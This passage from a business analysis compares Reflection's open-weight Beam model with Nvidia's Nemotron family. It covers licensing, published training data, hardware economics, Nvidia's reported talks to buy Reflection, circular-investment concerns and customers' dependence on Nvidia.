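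Nvidia publishes more of its training data than Reflection does. It released about three trillion tokens around the launch of Nemotron 3 and said it would publish everything it had the right to redistribute. In November it added a chemistry dataset, with recipes for turning Super VL into an agent for scientific research. A government department could therefore search at least part of a Nemotron model's training data, which it cannot do with Beam.

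Beam's Apache 2.0 licence is more familiar than Nvidia's own licence, which covers the first Nemotron 3 models. Nvidia's licence allows commercial use and modification, but a legal department that routinely approves Apache 2.0 would have to read Nvidia's terms and check whether they also apply to the newer models.

Nvidia also provides software for running the models. Dynamo spreads a model's work across many servers, and Nvidia promotes OpenShell as a way to build and run agents safely. Neither requires a company to use Nemotron. Dynamo works with vLLM and SGLang, for example, so a company could use it with Beam.

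Beam is probably the better choice for coding if a company has the hardware, since it scores higher than Super VL on the Artificial Analysis index. Super VL would better suit a company that has to process scanned invoices or has only one modest server. Ultra needs about as much memory as Beam but roughly twice the computation per token, so a company would want a clear gain in quality before choosing it.

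Nemotron also has better-known users. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists SAP, Salesforce and Shopify among the companies making custom models or agents with it. Briski, an Nvidia executive, doesn't say how much these companies use the results. Baseten and CoreWeave, which also sell access to Beam, are among the companies that help others customise Nemotron.

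Nvidia develops Nemotron with help from the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that contribute data, research and expertise. Its European members include Mistral, H Company and Black Forest Labs, and Nvidia announced on 1 December that cybersecurity companies had joined.

The same announcement introduced Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027. Nvidia says it will generate tokens five times faster. Hintze, in *KI-Agenten auf Speed*, reports this as up to five times the speed of comparable models. Nobody outside Nvidia can check the claim until the model is out. If it is correct, the model will challenge Beam on speed, which was Beam's best result in independent tests. Nvidia also plans to release Nemotron 3.5 Decision in mid-December. That model makes quick choices for an agent, so the agent needs less computing.

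### AI factories and the reason for free models

Nvidia calls a data centre built for AI an "AI factory" because it takes in electricity and data and produces tokens. Reflection uses the same term for what it hopes to sell. In such a factory, a business would combine the hardware, an open model and its own data on a site it controls.

An insurer might set one up as follows:

1. It installs GPU servers, with the power, cooling and networking they need.
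2. It loads an open model, such as Beam or Nemotron.
3. It trains the model on past claims and connects it to its claims software.
4. Agents process new claims, and staff correct their mistakes.
5. The corrections become training data for the next version.

The insurer keeps its records on site, and the model should get better at the insurer's particular work. But the insurer has to pay for all the equipment before it knows how much better the model will get. Nvidia has tried something similar. It put Nemotron models into AIP, the AI platform from the data company Palantir, to capture what Nvidia's staff know about managing a supply chain, and now promotes this combination to others.

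Nvidia doesn't need to charge for the models because it earns its money from the hardware. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its gross margin was about 75%. If Nvidia spent $200 million on training a Nemotron model, it would recover that sum if the model led to about $267 million of extra sales, or 0.25% of one quarter's data-centre revenue.

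A free model can easily lead to extra GPU sales. A bank that may not send its data to OpenAI has little use for a GPU server until it has a good model to run on it. It will probably also need more GPUs than a hosting company would for the same work, because its servers will often be idle. At the GTC conference in Washington in December, Nvidia urged companies to "own your own intelligence", according to *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026).

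Many closed models also run on Nvidia chips, so when a company moves from one of them to Nemotron, some of these sales replace ones Nvidia would have made anyway. Nvidia gains more when a company leaves a model that runs on chips designed by Google or Amazon.

This also makes it less odd that Nvidia invests in a competitor. If a customer chooses Beam over Nemotron, Nvidia can still sell the GPUs. The competition is much more dangerous for Reflection than for Nvidia, because Reflection has to make its money from software and services for customising models. Nvidia gives away much of the equivalent software and can keep doing so as long as it sells hardware.

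### The talks of October 2026

On 10 October, five days after Reflection announced Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it. The newspaper's sources thought the companies could reach a deal within weeks, but warned that the talks might fail.

According to the report, Nvidia could buy the whole company, increase its stake, perhaps while supplying more chips, or carry out an "acqui-hire", hiring Reflection's staff and licensing its technology without buying the company. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a separate Bloomberg source spoke of more investment or computing power and said the companies had not agreed any terms. Going by that source, a full takeover was less certain than some headlines suggested.

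An acqui-hire could avoid a long review by competition authorities. In the United States, companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them, but hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence usually does not trigger that requirement. Nvidia made such a deal with the chip startup Groq in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives joined Nvidia, while Groq kept its cloud business. The Justice Department is now investigating whether Nvidia structured that deal to escape review, which makes a second such deal riskier.

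Reflection would cost Nvidia less than six weeks of its recent profit at $27.5 billion, Reflection's valuation after its last funding round. It would also cost more than Groq or Hugging Face, though it has very little revenue and its model ranks twelfth at best among open-weight models. Nvidia would mainly be paying for the people who trained that model, and perhaps for their next model.

Eight weeks later, there was no public sign of a deal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November after a scandal about his private life, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. According to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026), the board does not intend to bring Huang back. An interim chief executive may be less willing to make a large and legally awkward purchase, but the talks could equally have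 continued in private or ended before Huang left.

A takeover would not affect existing copies of Beam, but it would matter to customers waiting for a better version. Nvidia would have little reason to develop Beam and Nemotron separately for long, and might well move Reflection's researchers to Nemotron. An acqui-hire could be worse for customers with support contracts, because Reflection would remain but many of its engineers would leave.

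### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Circular investment worries people because it can make demand look stronger than it is. If Nvidia buys $100 million of shares in a startup that spends it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia gets the money back and reports it as revenue, even though the startup may have no customers. At Nvidia's usual margin, the chips cost about $25 million to make, so it has in effect spent about $25 million for $100 million of shares.

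The circular deal creates additional revenue for Nvidia only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If Nvidia could have sold them to another company at full price, the deal is a worse bargain than it looks, because Nvidia has given up $100 million for the shares, like any other investor.

The greater danger is that the startup later finds no customers. It would then stop buying chips and its shares would become worthless at the same time, so Nvidia would lose both the sales and its investment. Something similar happened around 2000 to Lucent, a telephone equipment maker. It had lent money to young telecoms companies to buy its products, and when many of them went bankrupt, it lost the loans and the orders.

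Reflection on its own is far too small to do this to Nvidia. Its rent to SpaceX is $450 million a quarter, about 0.4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over the same period. Nvidia earns $800 million in profit in little more than a day. Other investors also provided about five-sixths of the money Reflection is known to have raised. Particle.news lists Sequoia, Lightspeed and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC among those in the October round. These investors presumably expected Reflection to succeed and had no chips to sell.

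The worry is more serious for Nvidia's investments as a whole. At the commonly quoted $50 billion per gigawatt, the capacity promised to Thinking Machines Lab alone would cost more than a hundred times what Reflection pays SpaceX in a quarter. Nvidia did not disclose how much it invested in Thinking Machines Lab, so outsiders cannot work out how much of that cost Nvidia's money will cover.

### One supplier, many models

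Reflection depends on Nvidia far more than the reverse. It trains on Nvidia's chips and, if Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, will distribute its weights through an Nvidia subsidiary. If Nvidia decided to favour its own Nemotron models, for instance by giving them better software support, Reflection could do little about it.

Nvidia's best reply is that open models give customers more choice. It makes this case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement by 25 companies and other organisations, including Reflection, Meta and Hugging Face, and apparently the same open letter that Microsoft published. The statement argues that open weights create competition among model developers and in chips, cloud services and applications, and that they protect customers from lock-in. It concedes that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released, but says that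 leaving advanced AI to a few closed providers is more dangerous.

The argument is convincing for models, because a company unhappy with Beam can replace it with Nemotron, Inkling or a Chinese model, often on the same server. It would be less convincing if Nvidia bought Reflection, since Nvidia would then own two of the main American alternatives.

It is weaker for chips, because a company that switches to another open model usually keeps the same hardware supplier. The statement also calls for the government to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power. That could help a company like Reflection, but much of the money spent on this would probably go to Nvidia.

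Still, open weights make it easier to leave Nvidia than a ready-made Nvidia system would. Beam's BF16 and FP8 versions use formats that other chips support. A server with eight of AMD's MI300X GPUs has 1,536 GB of memory, enough to hold Beam in BF16 with about 530 GB to spare. Both vLLM and SGLang run on AMD hardware, though a company would have to check whether Reflection's fused kernels work there and replace any that don't. It could not expect the same benefit from the NVFP4 version, which suits Nvidia's chips.
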